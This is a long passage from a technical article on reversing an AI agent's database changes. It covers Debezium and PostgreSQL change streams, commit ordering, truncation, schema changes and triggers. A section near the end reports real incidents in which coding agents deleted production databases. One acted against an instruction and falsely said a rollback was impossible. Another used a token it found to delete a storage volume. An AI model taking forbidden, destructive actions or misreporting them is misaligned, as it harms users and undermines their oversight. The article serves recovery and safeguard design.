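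This is still only a proposal. Mraz and colleagues want external services to accept the identifier, pass it on to any services they call and reverse all the effects associated with it. They leave open how databases, file systems and web services would agree on what one identifier means. Their experiments, in which two Claude models carried out four coding tasks under different schedules, don't test the identifier. In one task, a change to the web framework Django, running agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence, but the agents overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another agent had removed. After the planner added the missing dependencies, the parallel version succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. This supports tracking what agents read and write, but it is only indirect evidence about reversing database changes.

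The shop's refund would also be a difficult case for the proposal. The agent never called the refund job, so there was no call to carry the identifier. An orchestrator could link the refund to the agent only if it also recorded what the job read, but a scheduled job that predates the agent probably runs outside the orchestrator.

The shop can easily adopt part of this idea now by putting `s42` in the agent's tool-call record, the database label and the reference field of any payment request the agent makes. An investigator can then search all three for `s42`, though each system still needs its own method of reversal.

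## Transaction boundaries and the order of reversal

A search for `s42` finds the agent's transactions, but the shop must also undo them in the right order. Undoing T1 before T3 would leave customer 8's credit at 50 instead of 40. If each undo statement checks the current value, undoing T1 first fails instead, because its inverse requires a credit of 50 and the current credit is 90.

The undo should therefore reverse the agent's transactions in reverse commit order, just as it reverses the changes within each transaction from last to first. Writes that other people made in between need separate checks.

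### Finding the commit order

According to PostgreSQL's manual, logical decoding delivers concurrent transactions in commit order. A program that later reads the events from an archive has to recover that order, and neither the transaction number nor a row's log position is enough to do so. Neves (2023), in *CDC/ETL system on top of logical replication with pgoutput, custom client*, asked PostgreSQL's developers about log positions that seemed to arrive out of order. Euler Taveira, one of the developers, replied with a test in which three sessions inserted rows at the same time and committed in reverse order of their transaction numbers. Transaction 454542 came first in the stream and 454540 last. The rows' log positions jumped backwards between transactions, and only the commits' positions kept rising.

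The order of reversal matters when an agent works over several connections. Suppose transaction 910 changes an order. Transaction 911 then raises customer 8's credit from 90 to 95 and commits, after which 910 raises it to 99 and commits. Undoing the transactions from the highest number down would start with 911, although 910 wrote last. Sorting the row changes by log position would put the two credit updates in the right order, because no transaction can change a row while another has it locked. But it would also mix changes from different transactions together, so the shop could no longer undo one transaction at a time.

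### How Kafka separates a transaction's changes

A program that reads PostgreSQL's stream directly receives a begin message, the transaction's changes and a commit message. It should keep all three. Neves's program looked only at inserts, updates and deletes, so it couldn't tell whether it had received a whole transaction. The developer Andres Freund advised remembering the position of the last commit the program had safely stored. If the connection breaks partway through a transaction, the server sends the whole transaction again.

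Debezium separates these changes because, by default, it writes each table's changes to its own Kafka topic. Kafka preserves order only within a partition, which is one section of a topic, so a reader can receive T3's change to customer 8 long before its change to order 501. Decodable's *Aggregating Change Data Capture Events based on Transactional Boundaries* (2024) describes the same problem with a transaction that inserts a customer and an address. A reader may briefly see either row without the other, a state that never existed in the source database. An undo generator that ran before the change to order 501 arrived would correct customer 8's credit and leave the order cancelled.

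Debezium can supply the missing boundaries if an administrator sets `provide.transaction.metadata` to `true`. It is off by default, and it can't add boundaries to events that Debezium has already written. Once it is on, Debezium writes a BEGIN and an END event for each transaction to a separate topic. If T3 has the number 903, its END event might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "END",
  "id": "903:24024400",
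  "ts_ms": 1788256803000,
  "event_count": 2,
  "data_collections": [
    { "data_collection": "public.orders",    "event_count": 1 },
    { "data_collection": "public.customers", "event_count": 1 }
  ]
}
```

If the shop labels its transactions with a row in `agent_transactions`, the total is 3.

Each change event also gains a `transaction` field. Its `total_order` value is the event's position in the whole transaction, and its `data_collection_order` value is the event's position among changes to the same table. In *Transaction END marker in change event*, Boddu asked whether a program could recognize a transaction's last event without reading the extra topic. The documented fields don't allow this, since a `total_order` of 2 doesn't show whether a third event follows.

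### Reassembling the agent's transactions

Decodable built an experimental program that collects a transaction's events until their number matches the END event. An undo tool for PostgreSQL can use the same idea:

1. Read the topics for all captured tables and the transaction topic, from before the agent session began until after it ended.
2. Skip snapshot events and the empty records that Debezium adds after deletions.
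3. Put each change event into a buffer for its transaction number. In an `id` such as `903:24024400`, use only the part before the colon, because the log position after it differs between BEGIN and END.
4. If the buffer already has an event with the same `total_order`, compare the two. Drop the new one if its table, log position and row values are the same. If they differ, stop and report the conflict.
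5. When the END event has arrived, compare its counts with the buffer, table by table. The transaction is complete when all the counts match and no position is missing.
6. Sort the complete transactions by the log position in their END events, and select those labelled `s42`.
7. Generate inverse statements from the last transaction to the first and, within each, from the highest `total_order` down to 1.

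For MySQL, steps 3 and 6 change slightly. In Decodable's example, the transaction's `id` is a binlog file name and a position in that file, and BEGIN and END have the same `id`.

If the counts still don't match after a reasonable wait, the tool should report the transaction as incomplete and not reverse any of it, because reversing only the part that arrived could create a new inconsistency. Matching counts don't guarantee that the transaction is complete, because they cover only the events Debezium produced. If the publication leaves out the shipments table, T6 might look complete with no events.

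Decodable's program also has to emit transactions in commit order while new ones keep arriving. A large transaction may take longer to collect than a small one that committed after it, so the program holds the small one back. A tool that reads an archive after the session has ended can instead sort the transactions once it has collected them all. It should still write its buffers to disk, because transactions can be large. Decodable warns that one with several hundred thousand changed rows may be too big for a single Kafka message.

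### Duplicates and exactly-once delivery

Debezium was designed to deliver every event at least once, so some may arrive twice. Kafka Connect sends events to Kafka and records its reading position (the offset) a little later. If it crashes in between, it restarts from the old position and sends the same events again. Apache Kafka's *KIP 618 Exactly Once Support for Source Connectors* lists another cause, in which an old copy of a capture task keeps running after its replacement has started.

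A duplicate change event usually makes the undo fail a row count check, but in a table without a key it can damage data. If the event for the agent's insert in the loyalty points example arrived twice, the undo would delete two of customer 8's entries, one of them genuine.

PostgreSQL's transaction numbers eventually repeat, so remembering only the highest one isn't a safe way to spot old transactions. In *Transaction IDs in PostgreSQL transaction metadata topics subject to wraparound*, Benesch therefore asked Debezium to include the log position of each transaction's end, a 64-bit number that doesn't wrap around. The current `id` format includes a log position.

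Exactly-once delivery prevents most duplicates at the source. Kafka Connect writes a batch of events and its new reading position in one Kafka transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. It also stops old copies of a task from writing events. An administrator has to enable exactly-once delivery on every Kafka Connect worker. Programs that read the events should set `isolation.level` to `read_committed`, because otherwise they may also read events from failed Kafka transactions.

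Red Hat's release notes for Debezium 3.4.3 give conflicting statuses for exactly-once delivery with PostgreSQL. They first list it as generally available for all the core connectors, including PostgreSQL's. Further down, they list it as a Technology Preview for PostgreSQL, a status that Red Hat doesn't recommend for production. They also limit it to streaming there, so snapshots can still produce duplicates. A team that pays for support should ask Red Hat which status applies.

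The guarantee also has limits that no support contract changes:

- It doesn't preserve database transactions. By default, each Kafka transaction covers one batch of events from the connector, and T3's two events could fall into different batches.
- It ends at Kafka. A program that copies events into an archive can still crash and copy some of them again. AxonOps' *Kafka Connect Exactly-Once* suggests storing each event's topic, partition and offset as a primary key, which blocks these second copies. It doesn't catch an event that Debezium wrote to Kafka twice, because the two copies have different offsets.
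- Kafka's own transactions have a known bug. Juranek, in *Add EOS support into main Debezium connectors*, calls exactly-once delivery in Kafka Connect "inherently broken" because of it, but considers the failures edge cases and the feature good enough for many users.

Turning it on is worthwhile, but the undo tool should keep step 4, since the check costs little.

### Sorting Aurora DSQL's records

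Amazon Aurora DSQL's change stream, which AWS's *Amazon Aurora DSQL now supports change data capture (Preview)* (2026) announced in May, leaves more of the grouping and ordering to the program that reads it. It spreads records at random across the shards of a Kinesis stream. Records from different transactions can mix, and two changes to the same row can arrive in the wrong order.

AWS documents two ways to handle duplicate and out-of-order change records. A cache can track the newest commit time (`source.ts_ns`) for each row and discard older records. An undo tool needs those older records, so it should use AWS's method for audit logs, which removes duplicates and sorts the remaining records by commit time. It can then group them by transaction ID (`source.txId`).

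AWS's *Understanding CDC records* lists no END event and no count of a transaction's records. The tool therefore can't confirm that a transaction is complete, and AWS gives no maximum delay after which the tool can stop waiting. Because updates have no before-image, a late record, like a missing one, makes the tool restore an outdated value. Reading well past the end of the session and comparing the results with a backup reduce this risk.

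Each row appears at most once per transaction, so changes within a transaction can't overwrite each other. When a row's record exceeds 9 MiB, AWS splits it into fragments that have no commit time or transaction number. The tool has to match the fragments by their `chunk_id` and `index`, join them in order and verify the checksum.

### A session as a saga

The owner who asks to undo the agent's work probably thinks of it as one task, but the database recorded it as three transactions. If the agent had used autocommit mode, there would be six, and a long session could have hundreds. The database guarantees that each transaction is complete, but it doesn't record that they belong together.

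Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, studied tasks like this. A long transaction delays shorter ones by holding on to resources they need, so they proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, which they called a saga. Each step commits on its own, and other users' transactions can run in between. Each step also has a compensating transaction. If a saga fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating transactions backwards:

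*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T<sub>j</sub>*, *C<sub>j</sub>*, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a 2011 survey by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of an online bookshop that reduces its stock count, packs the books while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If no courier is available, the shop unpacks the books and refunds the customer, and only then increases the stock count. If the unpacking fails, the count should stay as it is because the books aren't back on the shelf.

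An agent session resembles a saga with no compensating steps written in advance. The change stream can supply inverse statements for the row changes, but somebody still has to design compensation such as refunding a customer or recalling a courier. Colombo and Pace describe a life cycle in which the system discards its compensating steps once the whole task succeeds. But an agent session can finish without error and turn out to be wrong a week later, so the shop should keep the change events after the session ends.

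### One undo transaction or several

Before undoing anything, the shop should stop the agent and close its database connections, or the agent may add a new transaction during the repair. A single undo transaction is best for the six changes in T1 to T3, because other users never see a half-repaired database and the whole undo rolls back if any statement fails.

The undo transaction keeps its locks until it commits, so in PostgreSQL other transactions can read the affected rows but can't change them until then. Working backwards also makes deadlocks more likely, because the undo locks rows in the opposite order to the programs that normally change them. One solution is to lock all the rows at the start, in the order those programs use, with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`. Setting `lock_timeout` to a few seconds makes the undo give up if it has to wait longer than that for a row.

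Reverse order doesn't always satisfy foreign keys. Suppose the orders table has an `ON DELETE CASCADE` rule and the agent deletes customer 7, who has order 501. PostgreSQL deletes the customer first and then the order, so an exact reversal inserts the order first and fails because customer 7 doesn't exist yet. If the foreign key is deferrable, `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL DEFERRED` postpones the check until commit, so both inserts must be in the same undo transaction. PostgreSQL foreign keys are deferrable only if declared that way. MySQL's InnoDB storage engine has no deferred checks, so the generator should insert the customer first. Switching off `foreign_key_checks` is riskier because MySQL doesn't recheck existing rows when it is switched back on.

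Undoing several hundred thousand rows in one transaction could block clerks for minutes and delay every replica. The shop can instead use one undo transaction for each of the agent's transactions, starting with the latest. If nobody else has changed the rows, each undo transaction returns them to an earlier state. Undoing T3, for example, leaves them as they were after T2. Other programs can act on these intermediate states, so it is sensible to pause the refund job until the whole undo has finished.

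If one of the agent's transactions is too large to undo all at once, the tool can undo it in batches. It helps to merge all changes to the same row first, so that no row appears in two batches. Related rows, such as customer 7 and order 501, should stay in the same batch.

If a reversal fails partway, the database can't roll back the undo transactions that have already committed. The tool should stop at the first failure, because continuing with older transactions could break the order of reversal. Colombo and Pace note that real systems rarely need a compensation for a compensation. In their bookshop example, a failed compensation goes to a human operator, which is sensible here too.

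After fixing the cause, the operator will want to run the tool again without repeating finished work. Checks in the WHERE clause don't fully prevent this. If a clerk has since raised customer 8's credit from 50 to 90 for a good reason, a second run of T3's undo would find the 90 it expects and remove the clerk's increase. A progress table prevents the repeat:

```sql
CREATE TABLE undo_progress (
  agent_session text,
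  commit_lsn    bigint,
  PRIMARY KEY (agent_session, commit_lsn)
);

BEGIN;
INSERT INTO undo_progress VALUES ('s42', 24024400);
UPDATE customers SET credit = 50
  WHERE id = 8 AND credit = 90;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'open'
  WHERE id = 501 AND status = 'cancelled';
COMMIT;
```

The progress row commits together with the repair. On a second run, the INSERT violates the primary key and the transaction aborts before it changes any data. The tool can then move on to T2. If the connection drops just after the tool sends COMMIT and it is unclear whether the commit succeeded, the tool can safely run the transaction again. If the repair is split into batches, the primary key also needs a batch number, and the batches must stay the same on every run.

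## Dropped tables, truncation, schema changes and other gaps in the stream

An undo generator can reverse only changes that reach it as row events. Some commands destroy data without producing row events, and some settings keep ordinary row changes out of the stream.

### Three ways to empty a table

The shop's orders table could lose its contents through any of these statements:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders;
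TRUNCATE orders;
DROP TABLE orders;
```

A DELETE without a WHERE clause is the easiest of the three to reverse. The database logs each deleted row separately, so the stream contains one delete event per order. If the events include the full old rows, the generator writes one INSERT per order.

TRUNCATE gives a PostgreSQL table a new, empty file and removes the old one at commit, without going through the rows. DROP TABLE removes the table's files and its definition. PostgreSQL doesn't log the deleted rows for either command, because crash recovery only requires a record of which files to remove. This makes both commands fast, even on huge tables. Developers often use TRUNCATE to clear test data, and an agent might run it for the same purpose while connected to the wrong database.

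Debezium can report a truncation of the orders table with an event like this (shortened):

```json
{
  "source": {
    "schema": "public", "table": "orders",
    "txId": 920, "lsn": 24031000
  },
  "op": "t",
  "ts_ms": 1788256900045
}
```

A truncate event has no `before` or `after` field. It also has no message key, so if the topic has several partitions, a reader may receive the truncation before an update that preceded it. The reader can recover the right order by comparing log positions. A statement that empties several tables produces one event for each table. For example, `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` also empties the `orders` table and any others that refer to `customers`.

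Many streams lack even the truncate event. Debezium has skipped truncations by default since version 2.0 (Debezium, *Change skipped.operations behavior to default to truncate*). An administrator can set `skipped.operations` to `none` to receive them. Otherwise, nothing in the stream signals the undo generator to stop, and the first sign of trouble may be an UPDATE that matches no row.

Row-level audit triggers don't fire for TRUNCATE. PostgreSQL allows a separate trigger for it, but that trigger receives no old rows. The PostgreSQL extension pg_trickle therefore writes a single marker row, as its *What Happens on TRUNCATE* describes. A trigger that runs before the truncation can still read the table, so it could copy the rows elsewhere or reject the command. Withholding the necessary privileges is simpler. The `agent_support` account can't truncate or drop the shop's tables, because it doesn't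 own them and has no TRUNCATE privilege. In MySQL, both commands require the DROP privilege.

Earlier events may still contain the lost rows. If the archive has no gaps, a program can recover them by replaying the table's events from Debezium's snapshot up to the truncation. Kafka's compaction rarely prevents this, because the program usually needs only the newest event for each key. If the table was dropped, someone must first re-create it from its original script. This process is closer to restoring a backup than to reversing a change, but it uses the same archive.

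### How the databases log schema changes

PostgreSQL's logical stream omits data definition language (DDL), the statements that create, alter or drop tables and other database structures, so a DROP TABLE does not appear in it. PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* tells administrators to keep schemas synchronized by hand. The release notes for version 19, which came out on November 19, 2026, list no DDL replication, though that version added replication of the sequence values used for new ids.

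A PostgreSQL reader can still notice some schema changes. According to PgCache, a caching project built on the stream, the server sends information about a table's changed structure. If an agent adds a column and then updates a row, the reader learns about the new column but doesn't receive the ALTER TABLE statement. A dropped table has no later row changes, so its events stop.

MySQL writes DDL statements, including TRUNCATE, to the binlog as text, even under row-based logging. Debezium parses these statements and can publish them to a schema change topic. According to Red Hat's *Debezium connector for MySQL*, each event includes the statement, its binlog position and the table's complete structure after the change. For a dropped table, the position shows exactly where a restore from backup should stop.

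Oracle's redo log also lets you reconstruct DDL statements. LogMiner shows the statement in `SQL_REDO` but leaves `SQL_UNDO` empty, because no single statement would restore the data.

| Statement | PostgreSQL stream | MySQL binlog | Oracle LogMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` without `WHERE` | Each deleted row | Each deleted row | Each deleted row |
| `TRUNCATE` | One event per table, without rows | The statement | The statement |
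| `DROP TABLE` | Nothing | The statement | The statement |

Kumar notes in *Support emitting TRUNCATE events in PostgreSQL pgoutput plugin* that PostgreSQL transactions cover TRUNCATE and nearly all DDL, so a program that drops a table after BEGIN can still roll back before it commits. By contrast, MySQL and Oracle commit any open transaction when they run a DDL statement.

### Recording dropped tables with an event trigger

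PostgreSQL can log DDL itself through event triggers, which run when someone creates, alters or drops a database object. A superuser could record dropped tables and columns like this:

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA audit;

CREATE TABLE audit.ddl_log (
  id      bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  txid    xid8 DEFAULT pg_current_xact_id(),
  login   text DEFAULT session_user,
  command text,
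  object  text,
  query   text DEFAULT current_query()
);

CREATE FUNCTION audit.log_drop() RETURNS event_trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO audit.ddl_log (command, object)
  SELECT tg_tag, object_identity
  FROM pg_event_trigger_dropped_objects()
  WHERE object_type IN ('table', 'table column');
END $$;

CREATE EVENT TRIGGER log_drop ON sql_drop
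EXECUTE FUNCTION audit.log_drop();
```

If the publication includes `audit.ddl_log`, a dropped table appears in the change stream as a row inserted into that log, with the agent's transaction number and login. The log has its own schema because `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE` would otherwise remove the log and its trigger along with the shop's tables.

This trigger can't save the table's contents, because PostgreSQL removes the table from its catalogs before the trigger runs. It can still block the DROP by raising an exception, which rolls the command back. A second trigger, on the `ddl_command_end` event, can record new and altered tables, and could also set each new table to REPLICA IDENTITY FULL. Event triggers don't fire for TRUNCATE or DROP DATABASE.

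### Oracle's recycle bin

Oracle normally keeps a dropped table in a recycle bin. If an agent drops the orders table, an administrator can bring it back with one statement:

```sql
FLASHBACK TABLE orders TO BEFORE DROP;
```

Oracle's *Flashback Technologies Features* lists the table's indexes, constraints and triggers among the things this restores. Foreign keys that refer to other tables are an exception, so the shop would have to re-create the link from orders to customers. The restored indexes and constraints keep the names Oracle gave them in the recycle bin until someone renames them.

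A dropped table can be missing from Oracle's recycle bin if the agent added `PURGE` to its DROP statement or if Oracle needed the space. TRUNCATE doesn't use the recycle bin. If the table is in the recycle bin, restoring it is safer than replaying events, because Oracle still has the original rows.

### Undo statements for a table that has changed

Even when the stream contains everything the generator needs, the generator may produce statements that no longer fit the table. This can happen if the shop's developers release a new version of their software between T3 and the undo.

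If the developers drop the `status` column from the orders table and start tracking each order's progress in a new table, the INSERT for order 502 will still name `status`. The database will reject it, and the whole undo transaction will roll back. Removing the column from the statement lets it run, but someone has to decide where the old value, "open", now belongs. If the developers add a required column instead, the old row has no value for it.

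If developers rename the `credit` column to `balance`, the statements that restore customers' credit fail until someone updates the column name in them. Failing is much better than running against the wrong column. Suppose the developers rename `total` to `total_euros` and add a new column called `total`, which holds cents. The INSERT for order 502 then succeeds but restores a 25-euro order as a 25-cent one. Updates are better protected than inserts because their WHERE clause checks for the value the agent wrote, which the new column is unlikely to contain.

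Restoring a deleted row can fail or alter its data if a column's type was narrowed after the deletion. Suppose the agent deleted an order with the status "awaiting payment", and the developers then limited the status column to ten characters. PostgreSQL allows this only if every remaining value fits, so the change may have succeeded because the agent deleted the one long value. The INSERT that restores the order then fails. MySQL outside its strict mode would shorten the text and give only a warning. PostgreSQL can also change numbers without warning, such as rounding a total of 25.50 to 26 if the column now accepts only integers.

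Schema changes can also make old events easy to misread. PostgreSQL decodes each change with the table structure that applied at the time, so its events have the right column names. MySQL's binlog normally identifies a row's values by position, so a reader that uses the current column list may attach them to the wrong names. binlog2sql has this weakness because it looks up the columns on the running server.

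Debezium avoids this problem by keeping a schema history. According to its documentation, the MySQL connector stores every DDL statement with its binlog position in a separate Kafka topic. After a restart, the connector replays those statements up to the point where it resumes reading, to recover the table structures as they were then. Another solution is to set `binlog_row_metadata` to `FULL`, which makes MySQL include column names and primary keys in the binlog. The default is `MINIMAL`, so the shop has to change it before the agent writes, and the undo tool must be able to use the extra information.

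Before running an undo, the shop should search its DDL log or schema-change topic for any change to the affected tables after the agent's first transaction. If it finds one, a developer should review every undo statement for those tables, including the ones that run without an error.

### Row changes that never reach the stream

The stream also omits some ordinary inserts, updates and deletes. Until recently, the most common case in MySQL was the foreign-key cascade. If the agent deleted customer 7 and an `ON DELETE CASCADE` rule removed order 501, InnoDB deleted the order internally and the binlog recorded only the customer's deletion. The undo would restore customer 7 and pass its row count check, but order 501 would still be missing.

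MySQL 9.6 moved this work from InnoDB to the part of the server that runs SQL statements. Oracle's *No More Hidden Changes* explains that the binlog now records the cascaded changes too. Administrators can still choose the old method by setting `innodb_native_foreign_keys` to `ON` at startup, but there is little reason to, since Oracle's benchmarks showed almost no difference in speed. Earlier versions, such as 8.4, still have the gap. So does MariaDB, though an entry in its issue tracker proposes logging the child rows as well.

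MySQL's *Replication and Foreign Keys* specifies that the server writes the child rows' events before the parent's. A generator working backwards therefore inserts customer 7 before order 501, which satisfies the foreign key without special treatment.

Audit triggers in MySQL also missed cascaded changes, because cascades did not run triggers on child tables. Oracle added an option to run them, `enable_cascade_triggers`, in MySQL 9.7, but it is off by default. On an older server, the shop can search earlier events for customer 7's orders and check whether they still exist.

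PostgreSQL doesn't write the contents of an unlogged table to the WAL, so changes to that table can't appear in the stream. Developers use unlogged tables for temporary data and fast imports, and an agent might create one for the same reasons. PostgreSQL doesn't allow a table to be made unlogged if a publication lists it by name.

A publication can also leave out tables or whole types of operation. One created with `publish = 'insert, update'`, for instance, sends no deletions. `FOR ALL TABLES` includes tables that don't exist yet, which is useful when an agent can create its own. Since version 19, administrators can combine it with an EXCEPT clause to leave out a few tables. This query lists tables in the `public` schema that a publication called `shop_cdc` doesn't cover, including unlogged ones:

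```sql
SELECT schemaname, tablename FROM pg_tables
WHERE schemaname = 'public'
EXCEPT
SELECT schemaname, tablename FROM pg_publication_tables
WHERE pubname = 'shop_cdc';
```

Writes made with MySQL's `sql_log_bin` set to 0 don't reach the binlog or the replicas, so comparing table checksums between the main server and a replica can reveal them.

### Production databases that agents have destroyed

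In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted a database of records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had told the agent not to change anything. In messages that Lemkin posted online, the agent reported running `npm run db:push` without permission. It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

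Pan's *The Data Rollback Problem* instead describes a DROP TABLE command and a four-hour restore from backups. Lemkin's posts are better evidence because he was running the project. The two accounts of the command may be compatible, since a `db:push` script usually runs a tool that changes a database's tables to match the program's code, which can involve dropping tables.

If that is what happened, undo statements would not have helped, because the stream would have contained no row deletions to reverse. A complete archive of earlier events could have supplied the rows, though Replit's own rollback was easier. DROP TABLE also removes rows that are only marked as deleted, which weakens Pan's argument that such soft deletes would have made recovery a matter of seconds.

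Some toolmakers have responded by removing dangerous commands. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma, a database toolkit, no longer has a command for resetting a database.

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials while working in a test environment and decided by itself how to fix them. It found an access token on the user's machine. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) shows the request that the agent then sent to Railway, the company's hosting provider. It was a single `curl` command that called `volumeDelete`,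 an operation in Railway's API, with the volume's identifier.

An AI coding agent's request deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the request also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup the company could find was three months old.

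Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for the company, explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps separate disaster backups off site. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended that delay to requests like the agent's. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project.

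Row-level reversal could not have helped PocketOS. The agent sent its request to the hosting provider, not to the database, so there was no transaction to log. Any log files on the same volume would have been deleted too. A stream archived elsewhere could have supplied the rows up to the last captured change, which is far better than a three-month-old backup. But a token with access to the whole account might also have let the agent delete an archive in that account, so the shop should keep its archive under a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach.

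Protection against deleted volumes doesn't necessarily cover commands run inside the database. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost a production schema asked for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS received. A reply called the cases "very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost a volume through Railway's own API, a kind of deletion Railway has safeguards for. The customer didn't blame an AI agent in the post, but an agent with the owner's login could run the same command. The PostgreSQL stream would contain no deleted rows to reverse, so without a backup the customer would need an archive of earlier events to rebuild the tables.

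## Why undo statements do not restore the exact earlier state

Even if every undo statement succeeds, the shop may not be back where it started. "Restored" can mean four different things:

| Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Identical stored data | The database's files, counters and internal row versions are the same as before T1 |
| Equal row values | Customer 7 has a credit of 100 again, and order 502 has its old contents |
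| Valid data | Every shipment refers to an existing order, and only cancelled orders have refunds |
| Cancelled effects | The money and the parcels have come back, and nobody is relying on a mistaken email |

Inverse statements are designed only to return rows to their earlier values. The resulting data is usually valid too, but not always, as the refund for the reopened order 501 shows.

### What still differs in the database

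Suppose the shop undoes T1 to T3 before anyone else writes. All five rows return to their old values, but the next order will probably get the number 505 instead of 503 or 504. PostgreSQL usually takes new ids from a sequence, a counter that gives out each number once. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a number stays used even if the transaction that took it rolls back, because otherwise other transactions would have to wait for that one to finish. A failed insert could explain why the shop has no order 503. MySQL's auto-increment counters also leave gaps.

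It's best to accept the gap. If the shop set the counter back, a new order could get the number 504, which may already appear in emails or on a packing list for the agent's order.

The exception is an agent that changes the counter by calling `setval`. If it sets the counter to 1, later inserts will fail when they reach numbers that existing orders use. Rollback doesn't reverse `setval`, and the change stream has no event for it. The shop can repair the counter by setting it to the highest order number in the stream, including deleted orders. It can also prevent the problem by withholding the UPDATE privilege on the sequence, which `setval` requires. An agent that only inserts rows needs only USAGE on the sequence.

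PostgreSQL 19 still doesn't include sequence changes in the stream. Fastware's *Closing a critical gap in PostgreSQL upgrade workflows with sequence synchronization* explains that logical replication ignored sequences through version 18. Version 19 can copy their values to a subscriber, but only when an administrator runs a command such as `REFRESH SEQUENCES`. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Replicating Sequences*, the original counter moves from 11 to 61 while the subscriber's copy stays at 11 until the next refresh. Comparing log positions can reveal such differences, but it may miss small ones because the server typically logs a sequence only once every 32 values. A shop that switches to a subscriber should refresh its sequences first, or new orders may get numbers that are already in use.

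The rows also have a different history. PostgreSQL writes a new version of a row for each update, so customer 8's row has had versions with credits of 40, 50, 90, 50 and 40. The latest version's hidden `xmin` column contains the undo transaction's number. This rarely matters, but some applications use `xmin` to check whether a row has changed since a user opened it. A clerk who opened customer 8's record before T1 may have to reload it, even though the credit is the same.

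Some columns describe the latest change to a row, and the undo shouldn't restore their old values. If it restores an old time in `updated_at`, a program that polls for recent changes will miss the correction and keep the agent's data. The undo should set this column to the current time. It should also raise a row's version number instead of restoring the old one. Suppose customer 8's row had version 12 before the agent changed it, 13 after T1, and 14 after a later change by the agent, and a clerk opened the row at version 13. If the undo restores version 12, the next ordinary edit produces another version 13. When the clerk saves, the version numbers match, so the clerk's program overwrites that edit. Setting the version to 15 in the undo avoids this.

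Undo statements normally don't need to set generated columns, because the database computes them from other columns. As of version 18, PostgreSQL computes them on reading by default, according to its release notes. If developers have changed the formula since T2, order 502's computed value will differ from the one in its before-image but will be consistent with the other orders.

If the shop has audit triggers, the six audit rows from the agent's changes remain and the undo adds six more. The shop should keep all twelve. The first six are part of the agent's transactions, so a generator that reverses everything in T1 would delete them, along with the row in `agent_transactions` that links T1 to session `s42`. The generator should therefore skip audit, history and label tables.

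### A trigger that counts the same order twice

Triggers can also make ordinary data wrong. Suppose the shop's `balances` table stores the combined total of each customer's orders. A trigger adds an order's total after an insert and subtracts it after a delete. Customer 8 starts with a balance of 25, for order 502. T2 deletes that order, which lowers the balance to 0, and inserts order 504, which raises it to 35.

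The stream now contains four events for T2, two for the orders and two for the balance. A generator that reverses all four, newest first, and doesn't check the current values produces this:

| Undo statement | What the trigger does | Customer 8's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Set the balance back to 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Delete order 504 | Subtracts 35 | −35 |
| Set the balance back to 25 | Nothing | 25 |
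| Insert order 502 | Adds 25 | 50 |

Both orders are correct, but the balance is 50 instead of 25 because it includes order 502 twice. The undo restored the old balance, and the trigger then added the order again. An undo that adds and subtracts differences would also go wrong, because the correction of −10, from 35 to 25, would be applied twice, leaving 15.

If the third statement's WHERE clause checked for a balance of 0, the undo would abort because the balance is −35. This protects the data, but the shop still needs a way to complete the repair.

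PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* describes the same problem in replication. If a trigger has already copied data between tables on the main server, it shouldn't run again on a replica that receives both changes.

### Keeping triggers from interfering

One solution is to reverse only the changes to orders and let the trigger correct the balance. Deleting order 504 lowers it from 35 to 0, and inserting order 502 raises it to 25. The stream doesn't show which rows a trigger wrote, but an audit trigger can record PostgreSQL's `pg_trigger_depth()`. It returns 1 for a change the agent made directly and 2 for a change made by a trigger that the agent's statement set off. This approach works only if the trigger reverses its original effect when the undo statements run. A trigger that gives new customers a bonus but does nothing when someone deletes them would leave the bonus behind.

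The alternative is to reverse all four changes with the trigger switched off:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER orders_balance;
-- undo statements for orders and balances
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE TRIGGER orders_balance;
COMMIT;
```

Foreign keys remain active while the trigger is off, and if the undo fails, the rollback also switches the trigger back on. The `ALTER TABLE` that disables the trigger locks the table against other writers until the transaction ends, so nobody else can insert an order while the trigger is off. On a busy table, this may cause a noticeable pause. If the undo has deferred foreign key checks, it must run `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the second `ALTER TABLE`, which re-enables the trigger, or that command will fail.

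`DISABLE TRIGGER USER` switches off all of a table's ordinary triggers, including those that record who made a change. It's safer to disable only the trigger that causes the problem, by name.

Setting `session_replication_role` to `replica` avoids the table lock and affects only the undo session, but it's much riskier. PostgreSQL implements foreign keys as triggers, so this setting also disables all foreign key checks, as postgresqlco.nf warns. It stops cascades too. A user in the PostgreSQL mailing list thread *session_replication_role 'replica' behavior* deleted a parent row in this mode and found that its child row was still there.

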